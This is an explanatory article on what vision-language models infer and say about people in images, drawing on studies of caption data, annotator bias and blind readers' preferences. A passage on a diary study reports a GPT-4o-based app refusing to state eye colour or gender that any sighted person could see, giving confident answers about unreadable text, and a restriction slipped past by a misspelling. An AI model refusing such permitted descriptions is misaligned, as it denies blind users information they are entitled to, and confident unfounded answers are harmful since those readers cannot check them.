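# What vision-language models should infer and say about the people in images

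## How a model describes a person, and whom the description affects

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, search picture collections and answer questions about a scene, and blind people use them to learn what a photograph shows. When a photograph includes a person, the model can describe only what is visible, such as grey hair or a wheelchair, or it can also infer that the person is Latina, sixty-five or angry. Developers have to choose how much the model should infer. Leaving out inferences deprives blind users of information that a sighted person takes in at a glance, but including them harms the people in the pictures when the model guesses wrong.

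### From photograph to sentence

Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a typical design. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical features, each representing a small patch. A network called the merger compresses every two-by-two block of features into one visual token, a list of numbers in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model takes in the visual tokens and the user's text, then writes its answer piece by piece, selecting at each step from the continuations that its training has made likely.

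The model writes "woman" in a description when the visual tokens and the words so far make it a likely next word, and that likelihood depends on the texts the model learned from. No part of this chain looks up the person's gender or age.

For many models, much of that text began as alt text, the written description that a web page can attach to an image. Alt text exists for blind and low-vision readers, who browse with a screen reader. *What is a Screen Reader?*, a handout from the Texas School for the Blind and Visually Impaired, defines a screen reader as software that converts the text on a screen, including alt text, into speech or Braille. If an image has no alt text, the screen reader has no description to convert.

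Many images on the web lack useful alt text. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group that scans the home pages of the top million websites every year, found none on 18.5% of images. Of the images that did have alt text, 13.4% had something repetitive or questionable, such as a file name or the word "image". According to *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026), the next year's scan found that more than one image in four still had missing or poor alt text, while the average home page had grown from 58.6 images to 66.6. Platforms have tried to fill the gap with automatic descriptions. Facebook began generating alt text for its users' photos in 2016 (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021, *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*). The early output was a list of tags. Microsoft's *Alt text that informs* quotes an interviewee who heard that an image might contain a person, shoes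 and a tree, and jokingly asked whether the person was wearing only the shoes.

Alt text is flawed training material because much of it does not describe the picture. The survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) reproduces a web photograph of a woman pointing at the camera, paired with the text "I got you". *Concadia* (2021) distinguishes descriptions, which replace an image for someone who cannot see it, from captions, which give it context. News photo captions often supply names, roles and motives that no viewer could get from the picture, and a model trained on captions can learn to supply them too.

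The web also shows some groups of people more often than others, and alongside different words. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled people in a public collection of 400 million web images with alt text, and found nearly 200 million figures large enough to label. About 42% looked male and 35% female. In images whose alt text contained crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict, people who looked Black 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often. The researchers then measured how much of the gender skew passes into CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, and into the image generator Stable Diffusion. Simple counts of how often each gender appeared with each social category in the data predicted roughly 60 to 70% of the variation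 in the models' gender bias across those categories. The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the concepts occurred with non-white people. Neither model writes descriptions, but some models that write them use CLIP as their vision encoder.

Recent developers lean less on raw alt text. The Qwen Team had an earlier Qwen model rewrite web captions into fuller ones, so one model's habits of description became part of the next model's training text. For *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), Deitke, Clark and colleagues had human annotators look at an image and talk about it for 60 to 90 seconds. A language model then tidied the transcripts into captions that averaged 196 words, against 11 in COCO, an older and widely used caption set. The annotators had seven questions to guide them, on such things as objects and their counts, any text, the background and the colours. None was about people,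 so each annotator decided whether to mention someone's gender, skin or build. One sample caption describes "a heavyset man" holding a weed trimmer. Such choices can lead to unequal mention, which means stating a category for some groups and leaving it unsaid for others. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) found that COCO annotators used a race word for 0.03% of the people who looked white and 0.54% of those who looked Black.

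After this first long stage, called pretraining, developers adjust what the model writes. Qwen3-VL's developers fine-tuned it on worked examples, trained it to imitate stronger models, and used reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes an early use of this stage to limit what a model says about people. OpenAI trained the model to give answers that human trainers preferred, and steered it to refuse when a user asked who was in a photograph. In the company's own tests, the model refused more than 98% of such requests.

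### Inferring and saying

A refusal changes what a model writes, but it doesn't necessarily change what the model has inferred from the image. Inference happens inside the model, which can infer something about a person without saying it, or say something it hasn't inferred.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models on pictures of workers whose gender no viewer could tell. An image generator made about 60 images of faceless or covered figures for each of 15 occupations, and a human checked them. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models used gender-neutral wording in practically every answer. When asked for a one-word guess, male or female, they mostly answered "male", even for jobs that women dominate. They labeled hairdressers male in 88 to 97% of images, although 92%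 of American hairdressers are women.

To measure gender associations inside the model, the researchers compared its internal representation of each visual token with a balanced list of male and female words and found the 20 nearest. Each female word counts +1 and each male word −1, and the average is the token's score at that layer. An image's score is the mean over the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly. For hairdressers and florists, the score leaned female in the middle layers but collapsed towards the last layer, and the model guessed male. Clothing also affected the score, and a nurse's female lean more than doubled when the scrubs were pink instead of blue. One model showed a milder form of the same pattern before any instruction training, which suggests that it originates in pretraining.

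A score based on nearness to word lists is indirect evidence that a model has inferred anything, but an intervention strengthens that evidence. When the researchers added a female direction to the visual tokens mid-network, the answer changed from male to female, while a random change of the same size had no such effect. The four models are small, open and now dated, so the percentages may not hold for the leading systems.

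A rule can restrict what a model says about a person or what it infers. Anyone can check whether a model obeys "Never state a stranger's race" by reading its output. Checking "Do not work out a stranger's race" requires examining the model's internals, and to obey it a developer might have to remove information that the model also needs for describing skin or hair. The choice between these rules matters because, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out, companies reuse the internal numbers of such models directly in image search, content ranking and automated screening. A rule about what the model says has no effect on these uses, since the model never writes a sentence.

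### Five levels of statement

In a hypothetical photograph of a public meeting, a person with brown skin and short grey hair sits in a wheelchair, their brow lowered as they speak into a microphone. A model could describe this person at five levels.

| Level | What the statement does | The person at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Visible feature | Reports something that a viewer could point to in the image | "A person with brown skin and short grey hair sits in a wheelchair and speaks into a microphone, brow lowered." |
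| Apparent category | Assigns a social category from looks and words it as an appearance | "The speaker appears to be a South Asian woman in her sixties." |
| Identity claim | States that the person is a member of the category | "She is South Asian, elderly and disabled." |
| Trait inference | States something about what is inside the person | "She is angry with the council and in poor health." |
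| Naming | Says who the person is | "This is Leela Marsh." |

The speaker's gender is unclear from the picture, so another model could just as easily write "man". People of many ancestries have brown skin. The wheelchair makes "disabled" a reasonable guess, but the speaker may be recovering from an operation. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant quoted by Hanley and colleagues, distinguishes skin colour, which one can see, from ethnicity, which one infers. Bahram is more interested in the wheelchair itself, which can be critical to know about in some contexts, than in identifying a disability.

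A lowered brow fits anger, concentration or bright lights. "She looks angry" is softer than "she is angry", but both describe a feeling, so both are trait inferences. Models readily make such inferences when disability comes up. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) compared neutral prompts with prompts that mentioned a disability across 15 models. They found that mentioning a disability led to more speculation, a worse emotional tone and more talk of what the person lacks.

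The table does not rank statements by certainty. If a card in front of the speaker reads "Leela Marsh", the name rests on firmer evidence than the ethnicity does; without a card or caption, the model would have to recognise the face to name her. OpenAI calls a conclusion ungrounded when nothing in the user's image or text justifies it. Its example is an answer to "what job does she have?" when the photograph holds no clue. If the user pastes in the newspaper's caption, "Retired nurse Leela Marsh opposes the clinic's closure", the name and occupation are therefore grounded. If the user supplies only the photograph, the model can abstain by leaving an attribute out or declining to answer a question about it.

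Describing only visible features still involves judgement, because someone chooses which features to mention. Hanley and colleagues observe that readers may infer a great deal from the few features mentioned. For example, they may guess a person's gender from "person" followed by "red nail polish". Hanley and colleagues add that people notice features such as skin tone and eye shape partly because societies sort people by them.

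### Perceived and self-stated categories

Apparent categories and identity claims often use the same words but are true under different conditions. "Appears to be a woman" is true if most onlookers would take the speaker for a woman, while "She is a woman" is true only if the speaker is one, which the speaker knows better than any onlooker. Strangers might take the person at the meeting for a Black woman, while he might describe himself as a Tamil man. Many disabilities are not visible, and a person can also look disabled without being so. Age is different because a date of birth settles it, however old the person looks.

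Observers also disagree with each other about a person's race or ethnicity. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images, the pair's agreement on race or ethnicity had a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers state that their labels record perceived gender and race, not how the people in the images identify.

Their gender classifier scored 97.2% on its test images, but the reference answers came from three other models, which in nearly every case had to agree before an image could enter the test. The score therefore measures how often the classifier agreed with those models on easy images, not how often the people shown would accept the label.

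### Who is affected

Four parties have a stake in what the model writes.

- **The depicted person**, who usually takes no part in the conversation, can gain a fair portrait and can lose privacy, or acquire a false or demeaning label without ever learning of it.
- **The reader** gains what sighted people get by looking, which is why blind testers pressed OpenAI for descriptions of faces, and loses when the description leaves out something that matters or misleads someone who cannot check it.
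- **The person who posted the image** gains a wider audience without the work of writing alt text, and gives up some control over what their picture conveys.
- **Anyone who later acts on the description**, such as a recruiter, a moderator or a police officer, gains a quick way to search and sort images and risks treating a guess as a fact.

Suppose the local newspaper posts the photograph from the meeting and a model writes the alt text "an angry woman in a wheelchair". A blind subscriber learns that the speaker was in a wheelchair, but is also told that she was angry, when she may only have been squinting at the lights. The newspaper has published a claim that its photographer never made. A year later, a security firm searches the archive for angry people at council meetings and finds her.

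## Finding out what blind and low-vision readers want

Blind and low-vision readers generally want more information about the people in images than descriptions give them. They disagree about when a description should mention race, gender or disability, and about who should choose the words. Most of the evidence comes from interview studies with 16 to 28 participants each. Studies this small can show what readers want and why, but not how common each view is.

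### What readers want on different sites

For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people in the United States about images on seven kinds of site and document. During the interviews, participants opened several of these on their phones and talked through the images they found. They wanted to hear different things about people depending on where the image appeared.

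| Where the image appears | What participants wanted to know about people |
|---|---|
| News | Who they are, what they are doing, their expressions and, in some stories, their race or ethnicity |
| Social networks | Who is in the picture, their expression and body language, any remarkable clothing |
| Shopping | The model's build and how the garment fits |
| Employers' sites | Expressions, dress, the diversity of the staff or board |
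| Dating | Hair and build; for some, also eye colour, race or skin tone, and tattoos |
| Work documents and e-books | Nothing specific; mainly whether the image matters to the text |

The reasons were mostly practical. One participant wanted to know whether an employer's staff looked miserable, and another whether its board was "a bunch of white guys". A news reader wanted race mentioned as a check on racial profiling by the press. On Facebook, participants wanted to know people's expressions so they could decide how to respond to a post.

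At least one participant wanted gender mentioned on five of the seven kinds of site, and at least one wanted race mentioned on five. Facial expression came up for four kinds, body shape for two, and eye colour for one. Stangl and colleagues deliberately did not count how many people held each view. They also left out the ratings they had collected, because one person's middle score meant indifference and another's meant an ethical worry. The preferences about dating sites are the least reliable, since no participant had ever used one.

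Participants disagreed about whether and when descriptions should mention race. Some wanted it mentioned in stories about social justice or culture, some wanted it whenever a sighted person could see it, and others doubted that anyone could judge it accurately from a picture. Some also did not want opinions about people's looks. One man did not want a third party telling him that someone was handsome.

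*Accessibility of Profile Pictures* (Mott, Tang and Cutrell, 2023) summarises a follow-up study in which Stangl and colleagues placed the same photograph of people in a park in different contexts. On a news site, participants wanted to know about the park, what the people looked like and what they were doing. On a social network, they wanted to know how the people were related and what they were experiencing. A photograph alone often doesn't show either of those, but the text around it may, so Stangl and colleagues recommended that description systems use the page as well as the image. The systems of 2020 used only the image. A vision-language model can use both if the developer supplies the page.

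### Readers who are also in the picture

A bad description can mislead a blind reader or misrepresent a blind person in the photograph. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who were unusually exposed to both risks. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or people of colour, 11 were non-binary or transgender, and three belonged to both groups.

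Nineteen of the 25 participants knew that other people had misrepresented them, and 13 said that this had affected them badly. The 13 included nine of the 11 who were non-binary or transgender but only four of the 17 people of colour. Other blind people made some of the mistakes. One Indian woman said that blind acquaintances regularly took her for white because of the way she spoke.

The participants rarely stated such categories when they described themselves. Twenty-two posted photographs at least once a month, and 21 of those people wrote descriptions. Twenty regularly described what they were doing, 20 described their clothes, and 17 mentioned things like a white cane or guide dog. Only three gave their race, gender and disabilities, and only now and then. Most participants were posting for friends who already knew what they looked like. Of the 19 who left their appearance out, 16 said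 they would consider including it if they were speaking about their race, gender or disability, and 11 if the post was public.

Participants wanted to know much more about other people. Nineteen wanted to know people's appearance when the conversation was about identity. About half wanted it to tell who was in a room with them, and about half to learn who appears in the media. Ten wanted it when looking for a particular perspective, such as a Black business owner's. One participant discovered late that a colleague was Black, and regretted missing the conversations they might have had about pay. Another distrusted hair products aimed at people whose hair was unlike hers. A third hadn't known that an activist was a woman, and fell out with her when she told him he was arguing the way men typically do with women.

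Several participants nonetheless opposed including appearance in every description. A sighted viewer may notice something else first, so always mentioning race gives it more weight than it would have at a glance. Some feared that such descriptions would encourage prejudice among blind readers, or pressure people from minorities to reveal more about themselves than they wished.

Nearly all the participants wanted describers to use the depicted person's own terms if they could ask that person or consult their profile. If not, 24 of the 25 considered concrete visual details more appropriate than identity labels, and 24 thought AI descriptions would be more respectful if they followed the same rule. A writer can mention skin tone, hairstyle, clothes or a cane without guessing at race, gender or disability. As one participant pointed out, two people who look the same may differ in all three.

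The rule was harder to apply. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, because being recognised matters to them and a list of clothes doesn't achieve that. Some people of colour worried that the words "light" and "dark" reinforce colourism, prejudice based on the shade of someone's skin. One man asked what "medium skin tone" means to a reader who cannot perceive colour. Two participants thought sighted describers should share any assumptions they make about identity, because otherwise blind readers would not know about them.

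The group split over whether AI should describe such things at all. Many had tried Microsoft's Seeing AI, an app that guessed people's age and gender. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, had photographed themselves, and the app sometimes described them as a 35-year-old woman and sometimes as a 50-year-old man. Six of the 25 wanted companies to release AI descriptions of appearance and improve them over time. Nine wanted companies to deal with the likely harms before releasing them, and ten doubted that AI was suitable for the task. Twenty-four wanted people in images to control how AI describes them and to be able to opt out.

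These numbers are weak evidence about blind people in general. Bennett and colleagues recruited their 25 participants through activist groups, so the participants were more used than most to discussing identity and bias. Even in a random sample of that size, six in favour would be compatible with anything from about 9 to 45% support in the population. Fifteen participants brought up biased AI themselves, and the interviewers raised it with the others. The preference for visible features is much more one-sided, and the reasons for it don't depend on the sample. But a group of white, cisgender blind readers, who have less to fear from a wrong label, might care more about being told the category.

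### Categories, equipment and "appears to be"

The interviews by Mott and colleagues seem at first to suggest the opposite. Sixteen screen reader users explored invented profiles while imagining that they were hiring someone, making professional contacts or joining a video game forum. They heard four descriptions of each profile picture. The first gave only a name, and the second gave gender, hair colour and eye colour. The third added race, clothing, pose and background, as in "a Black woman with brown eyes and black hair wearing red glasses". The fourth was the third description reworded in the first person and read by a voice actor who shared the pictured person's gender and race.

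Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred the two detailed versions. In the hiring scenario, one wanted to know whether a candidate had dressed suitably, and another was glad the description mentioned a wheelchair, which let them plan accommodations before the candidate had to ask. In the networking scenario, a woman wanted to know whether a company employed people from her communities. Two participants feared that stating race or gender would invite discrimination, and one of them wanted race removed from a description he otherwise liked.

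This result is compatible with the interviews by Bennett and colleagues because the tasks differed. Here the profiles were invented and the researchers had written the labels, so no participant had to consider what happens when a label is wrong. Participants also chose between more and less detail, not between "a Black woman" and "a woman with dark brown skin". Everyone heard the versions in the same order, ending with the most detailed, which may have made them favor detail. The study therefore shows that readers find categories useful when they can rely on them. One participant said she would feel better about a label for race or disability if the depicted person had written it, since someone might prefer "Indian" to "Asian".

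Mott and colleagues also asked seven sighted employees of a technology company to write alt text for their own profile pictures. Four mentioned their gender and three their race or ethnicity. One wrote only that she was young, lively and "looking to go above and beyond". After listening to the sample descriptions, all six whose picture showed a person included both gender and race, and the employee who had called herself lively now described her hair, smile and striped top. Sighted writers may leave details out because they don't know readers want them, and examples can change that quickly. Three of the seven still worried about disclosure. One said she would not want her alt text on a professional network to mention that she was pregnant.

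A describer cannot ask a fictional character how they identify. For *That's in the eye of the beholder* (2021), Edwards, Polster and colleagues showed 25 disabled people illustrations of fictional characters that Google had commissioned for its designers. They held nine focus groups and 19 interviews, and revised the characters' descriptions after each session based on what they heard. Eleven participants were blind or had low vision, so the results mix the views of people who rely on descriptions and people who do not. *The Who and How of Image Accessibility in Practice* (Edwards, 2023) gives the full account.

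A third of the participants discussed naming a character's equipment instead of the disability. "A white cane" gives the reader information that "a blind adult" does not, and it avoids suggesting that someone looks blind, which one participant said many blind people find insulting. But describing only what is visible can leave out useful information. A blind man objected to "a dog wearing a harness" because many dogs wear harnesses, whereas "service dog" explains why the dog is there. Naming equipment also helps only readers who recognise it. A sighted participant was puzzled by "white cane" because part of the cane in the picture was green.

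Some participants accepted an apparent category as a compromise. One suggested "appears to be a woman" when the writer does not know the person's gender. A blind man found "appears to be African American" much more evocative than "medium dark skin tone". Another blind man said that the label "Sikh" is no help to a reader who does not know what a Sikh man looks like. A category can replace a description only for readers who already associate a look with it, and many people blind from birth may not.

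One woman of colour wanted writers who give anyone's skin tone in a set of images to give everyone's. She had noticed that novels describe the skin of characters of colour but never mention that the others are white. Participants also wanted descriptions to start with what matters most for the image's purpose. If a photo shows someone with vitiligo, a condition that leaves pale patches on the skin, the description should mention the patches in the first line when the photo accompanies an article about vitiligo, but can mention them later when it accompanies a story about the person's holiday.

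### When the reader cannot check the answer

Conversational assistants have since made AI descriptions far more useful, and readers trust them more. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people each use an app that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described a photograph in one sentence and then answered questions about it. The researchers collected 551 entries and checked the answers against the photographs.

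The opening sentence contained no errors in 91.8% of entries. Answers to follow-up questions were less reliable: of 549 questions answerable from the photograph, GPT-4o got 22.2% wholly or partly wrong and declined to answer 10.8%. Participants still rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. The same research group had measured satisfaction of only 2.76 with an older captioning system. GPT-4o is now an old model. About half of the questions concerned text or the identity of objects, so 22.2% is not an error rate for descriptions of people.

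Participants typically gave low trust ratings after errors they discovered at once, by acting on the answer or by asking someone sighted. For example, one man asked whether his cheese had blue mould on it. The app answered no, but a friend nearby saw the mould. Had he been alone, he would not have known the answer was wrong. Trust ratings therefore reflect the errors that users catch, and they can stay high while other errors go unnoticed.

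Some mistakes about people are harder to catch than others. The friend who saw the mould could also have checked a stranger's hair colour, but only the stranger could have confirmed being Latina or non-binary. Readers therefore have a reason to prefer descriptions of visible features, apart from respect for the people shown.

An error can also stay with a reader after someone corrects it. One of Bennett's participants said that blind readers form their first picture of an image from the AI description, and that a later correction leaves them comparing the two. A participant in the study of fictional characters said that racism and homophobia spread through the blind community partly through the tone of sighted relatives' descriptions.

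A model can warn readers by expressing doubt. MacLeod and others, cited by Mott and colleagues, found that phrases such as "I'm not really sure" affected how much blind people trusted an automatic caption. Stangl and colleagues proposed offering several descriptions of the same image, which readers could compare to judge accuracy. If one description mentions a man and another a woman, the reader knows to be careful. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can share a bias, as when several labelled faceless hairdressers male.

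In the diary study, the model often declined to answer because a topic seemed sensitive, yet it gave confident answers about text too blurred to read, so its abstentions were a poor guide to its reliability. It repeatedly refused to answer one participant's questions about gender or eye colour, while two others learned about their own appearance without difficulty. Another got past the restriction by accident when a misspelling turned his request into "Discord a man there". Refusing to state eye colour withheld something that any sighted person could have seen.

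Only 2.3% of the participants' goals concerned their own appearance, such as whether a face mask sat properly or clothes matched, and 0.6% concerned describing other people. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues weighted these shares so that the heaviest users did not dominate. The model refused most requests to describe other people, and participants may have stopped trying, so the low figure does not prove a lack of interest.

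### What follow-up questions change

Participants in the diary study asked at least one question in 68% of entries. When readers can ask questions, the first description doesn't have to include everything a reader might want. A model can begin with what the people are doing and describe skin tone, hair or build on request. That would ease the worry that descriptions make too much of appearance, and the answer would go to one reader instead of becoming a published label. This approach also suits several participants in the study of fictional characters, who wanted to choose between a short description and a long one.

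However, asking takes effort. One diary participant compared it to "pulling teeth", and others did not want to dictate questions in public. Readers also need a reason to ask. Someone who hears "a woman at a desk" may never think to ask whether she uses a wheelchair, whereas a sighted colleague would notice.

With ordinary alt text, readers can't ask questions, so the writer has to choose one set of details for everyone. Readers of the alt text for the public meeting will learn about the speaker's wheelchair and grey hair only if the writer includes them. An assistant could leave out the hair and mention it if a reader asks.

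## Finding out what annotators infer and which inferences people accept

Nearly all the blind readers Bennett and colleagues interviewed preferred concrete visual details to guesses about identity. But the people who write captions for training data, mostly crowdworkers paid to do small online tasks, often guess at family ties, jobs, ancestry and motives that the photograph does not show. They also mention race mainly when the person is not white. Models trained on their captions reproduce these patterns.

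Researchers have separately asked crowdworkers and the wider public which conclusions software should draw from a face. On average, people accept some, such as whether someone wears glasses, and reject others, such as how intelligent someone is. Their views on gender and skin colour depend on what the software is for.

### What caption writers add

Flickr30K is a collection of more than 30,000 photographs, each with five captions by crowdworkers, which researchers used to train and test early captioning models. The dataset rested on an untested assumption that the captions contained only what a viewer could get from the image. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) compared captions with photographs and found many that went further. In one picture, a blonde woman and a bald man with folded arms stand looking at each other. Only one of the five captions describes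 just that. Two describe her boss telling her off, another describes a manager discussing an employee's performance, and the last describes two colleagues talking about work.

Such additions fall into six kinds in van Miltenburg's analysis.

| What the annotator guesses | Example |
|---|---|
| Activity | Two people looking at each other are discussing job performance |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is African-American, wherever the picture was taken |
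| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A man is fastening a climbing harness to have fun |
| Relation | An older person with children is their parent |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphic designer |

All six are ungrounded inferences. Van Miltenburg found them by inspecting part of the collection, so they do not show how common such inferences are. Gatt and others provide some evidence of that. They collected descriptions of photographs of faces and checked a portion of them. According to *Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018), about 85% of the checked descriptions mentioned physical features, 44% mentioned emotions and 46% included something the writer had inferred.

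The same three researchers sorted 3,401 different labels for people in Flickr30K, all ending in a word such as "man" or "girl", into 20 categories. Several cover visible features such as hair and clothing. Others cover religion, attractiveness, mood, social group, and states such as being drunk or pregnant. The crowdworkers had been told not to make unfounded assumptions, but not who would read the captions or why, so they had little basis for choosing which kinds of detail to include. Van Miltenburg and colleagues thought that automatic descriptions of religion, weight or social group would probably do more harm than good.

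Annotators often make the same guess, and a developer may mistake their agreement for accuracy. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen report that workers writing in Dutch, English and German all described an older woman in one photograph as a grandmother, though the picture doesn't show whether she was. Other additions are correct because the worker has relevant knowledge. One Dutch worker recognised the Tuileries garden in Paris, while an American thought the same picture showed the Washington Monument. A model trained on such captions can't distinguish the correct identification from the mistaken one.

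### Whose race the captions mention

To test whether annotators mention race more often for some babies than for others, van Miltenburg searched Flickr30K for captions that gave a baby's race or skin colour, then sorted all the pictures with the word "baby" in a caption by the baby's race. The search found such captions for 3 of the 66 pictures of Asian babies (about 5%), 4 of the 36 pictures of Black babies (about 11%) and 5 of the 504 pictures of white babies (about 1%). When a picture's captions mentioned that a baby was white, only one of the five annotators had mentioned it, compared with an average of three out of five for Asian babies.

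Twelve pictures are little evidence, but Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky found the same pattern in the larger set of COCO captions in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*. Captions rarely called someone white, and 26.9% of those that did also mentioned a person of another race. Van Miltenburg and colleagues compared Dutch, German and English captions for 1,014 photographs. The Dutch and German writers called people white only to contrast them with someone else in the picture, and so did the English writers, with five exceptions.

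One explanation is that annotators treat the majority where they live as the default. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite evidence from Asia that fits this explanation well. English-speaking annotators called a woman taking a photograph "Asian", while Chinese annotators called her middle-aged. Japanese annotators describing COCO images, which mostly come from Europe and the United States, kept using words like "foreign" until the researchers forbade it.

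Annotators also mention race or ethnicity for other reasons. They often mention ethnicity when someone wears traditional dress, such as a kilt, which people may wear to show that they belong to a group. A worker who fears that a client will reject a bland caption may mention race just to have something specific to write.

An annotator's own background can matter too. Otterbacher and others, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that annotators describe members of their own group differently from other people. Zhao and colleagues checked whether this affected their own labels for COCO, since 77.1% of their annotators were white. Annotators of different races disagreed about a person's skin colour no more than annotators of the same race did. But these annotators had to rate everyone's skin colour from 1 to 6 or answer "unsure", whereas a caption writer first decides whether to mention skin at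 all. Asking the same question about every person removes that decision, which is one reason skin colour is mentioned for some people and not others.

### Gender when the person is hard to see

Caption writers routinely mention gender. "A man" is the most common way to begin a caption in the English, Dutch and German data, and writers often choose it on poor evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) built *REVISE*, a tool that searches image collections for skewed patterns, and tried it on OpenImages, a large public collection. Many people in its images are too small for an annotator to determine their gender, but annotators still labelled them male 69% of the time, especially on sports fields and in parks. Men may be the majority in those places, but that does not show that any particular figure is a man.

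Zhao and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 28,315 people in COCO images and allowed them to answer "unsure". The result was "unsure" for 26.6% of the people, even though the researchers had left out the smallest figures. Workers contradicted each other most often over children, people with hidden faces and people who did not fit a stereotype, such as women with short hair.

Zhao and colleagues compared these judgements with labels that earlier researchers had derived from COCO's captions. Those researchers counted an image as male if at least one caption said "man" and none said "woman", and the reverse for female. For 5,413 images with such a label, the new judgements agreed with 66.3% of the labels and contradicted 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% of images had no single reliable gender, for instance because the person was too small or both men and women were present. Caption writers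 therefore seldom contradicted the more careful observers but often settled on one gender when the observers did not.

### How a guess passes into a model

A snowboarder in a helmet and goggles shows how this happens.

1. A crowdworker who cannot see the snowboarder's face writes "a man on a snowboard".
2. During training, the model receives the picture and the first word, "a", and gives every possible next word a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make "man" more probable.
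3. After many such examples, the model associates snowboards with "man", because the board helps to predict what crowdworkers write.
4. Given a new picture of a woman on a snowboard, the model may find "man" the likeliest word and write it.
5. Developers score the model by comparing its captions with human ones. If the human captions say "man" for a snowboarder whose face is hidden, a model that writes "person" gets a lower score for being careful.

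The fourth step can make the skew worse. If the model gives "man" a probability of 70% from the scenery alone and always writes the most likely word, it will write "man" every time. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent this by training a captioning model called Equalizer with two additional penalties.

For the first penalty, they covered the person in the picture with a mask, leaving only the surroundings. The penalty was the gap between the model's probabilities for the two words:

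|P("woman") − P("man")|

With the person hidden, the model can avoid this penalty only by making the two words equally probable, which weakens the link between snowboards and men.

The second penalty, applied when the person was visible, was the probability of the wrong gender word divided by the probability of the right one. Suppose the human captions use "woman", and the model gives 0.5 to "woman", 0.2 to "man" and 0.3 to "person". The penalty is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The calculation leaves out "person", so the model can keep it as a cautious alternative. Burns and colleagues added both penalties to the ordinary one for departing from the human caption, and gave the masked-picture penalty ten times the weight of each of the others.

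They compared Equalizer with a standard model, which used the wrong gender word in 12.8% of cases when the test pictures showed about three men for every woman. When the numbers were equal, the standard model's error rate rose to 19.3%, which suggests it had been relying on men being more common. Equalizer made fewer errors, more often based its choice on the part of the picture showing the person, and wrote "person" when it was not confident. But the caption writers' gender words were still treated as the right answers. Burns and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the people in the pictures about their gender, so Equalizer learned to reproduce the gender that annotators inferred from how visible people looked.

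Models picked up race words less readily. Of six captioning models that Zhao and colleagues tested, five never used them. The sixth, one of the newer designs, used racial or cultural terms in 14 captions. For ten of those images, no human caption contained such a term, so the model had inferred it rather than repeating what annotators wrote about the image. For example, it labelled one street scene "a mexican restaurant", although the picture showed a farmers' market.

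These models are long obsolete, but newer ones still tend to guess "male", as the faceless hairdressers in the 2026 tests by Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed. Replacing crowdworkers' captions with text from the web does not remove the problem either. In *Uncurated Image Text Datasets Shedding Light on Demographic Bias* (2023), Garcia, Hirota and colleagues added demographic labels to part of a widely used set of web captions. They warn that the problem may be getting worse in such loosely controlled data.

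### Who decides what the labels mean

A worker who doubts a label can rarely change it. *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study by Miceli and others of two companies that label images for paying clients. The client's interests largely determined how workers interpreted the images, and the companies' management structure left workers no room to voice ethical concerns. Miceli and others concluded that whoever pays can impose meaning on the images. If the client's form offers only "male" and "female", the worker has to pick one, even for a distant figure on a sports field.

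A client can design a better form. The "unsure" option in COCO kept guesses about roughly a quarter of the people out of the data. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (2021), which relabels people in OpenImages, instead records gender presentation, with values such as "predominantly masculine". These labels make clear that they record an annotator's impression, which gives a developer grounds to train a model to write "appears to be a man" instead of "a man". Neither change affects who is in the pictures, and masculine presentation still predominated in OpenImages after the relabelling.

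### Asking crowdworkers what AI should infer

Engelmann and colleagues asked 3,745 crowdworkers whether software should draw such conclusions at all. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, because its workers had labelled some of the most important image collections. Half the participants read about a company whose AI scans social media users' portraits to choose which products to advertise to them. The other half read about an AI that scans job applicants' photographs to help decide who is suitable. The researchers treated advertising as the low-stakes use and hiring as the high-stakes one.

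Participants considered eight inferences that the AI might make from a portrait. For each inference, they rated how much they agreed that it was, for example, fair, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). They then explained their rating in writing. Participants didn't see a portrait, because the impression a particular face makes could have influenced their answers.

The wording of the question could also have influenced the answers, so each participant saw one of six adjectives (reasonable, fair, justifiable, acceptable, responsible or appropriate), and half the participants also saw a dictionary definition of it. With two scenarios, this made 24 groups. Neither the adjective nor the definition had a significant effect, so the wording doesn't seem to have shaped the answers.

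The averages for all eight inferences appear in a separate *Appendix* (2022) by Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues.

| Inference | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.03 | 3.16 |
| Gender | 2.66 | 3.82 |
| Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
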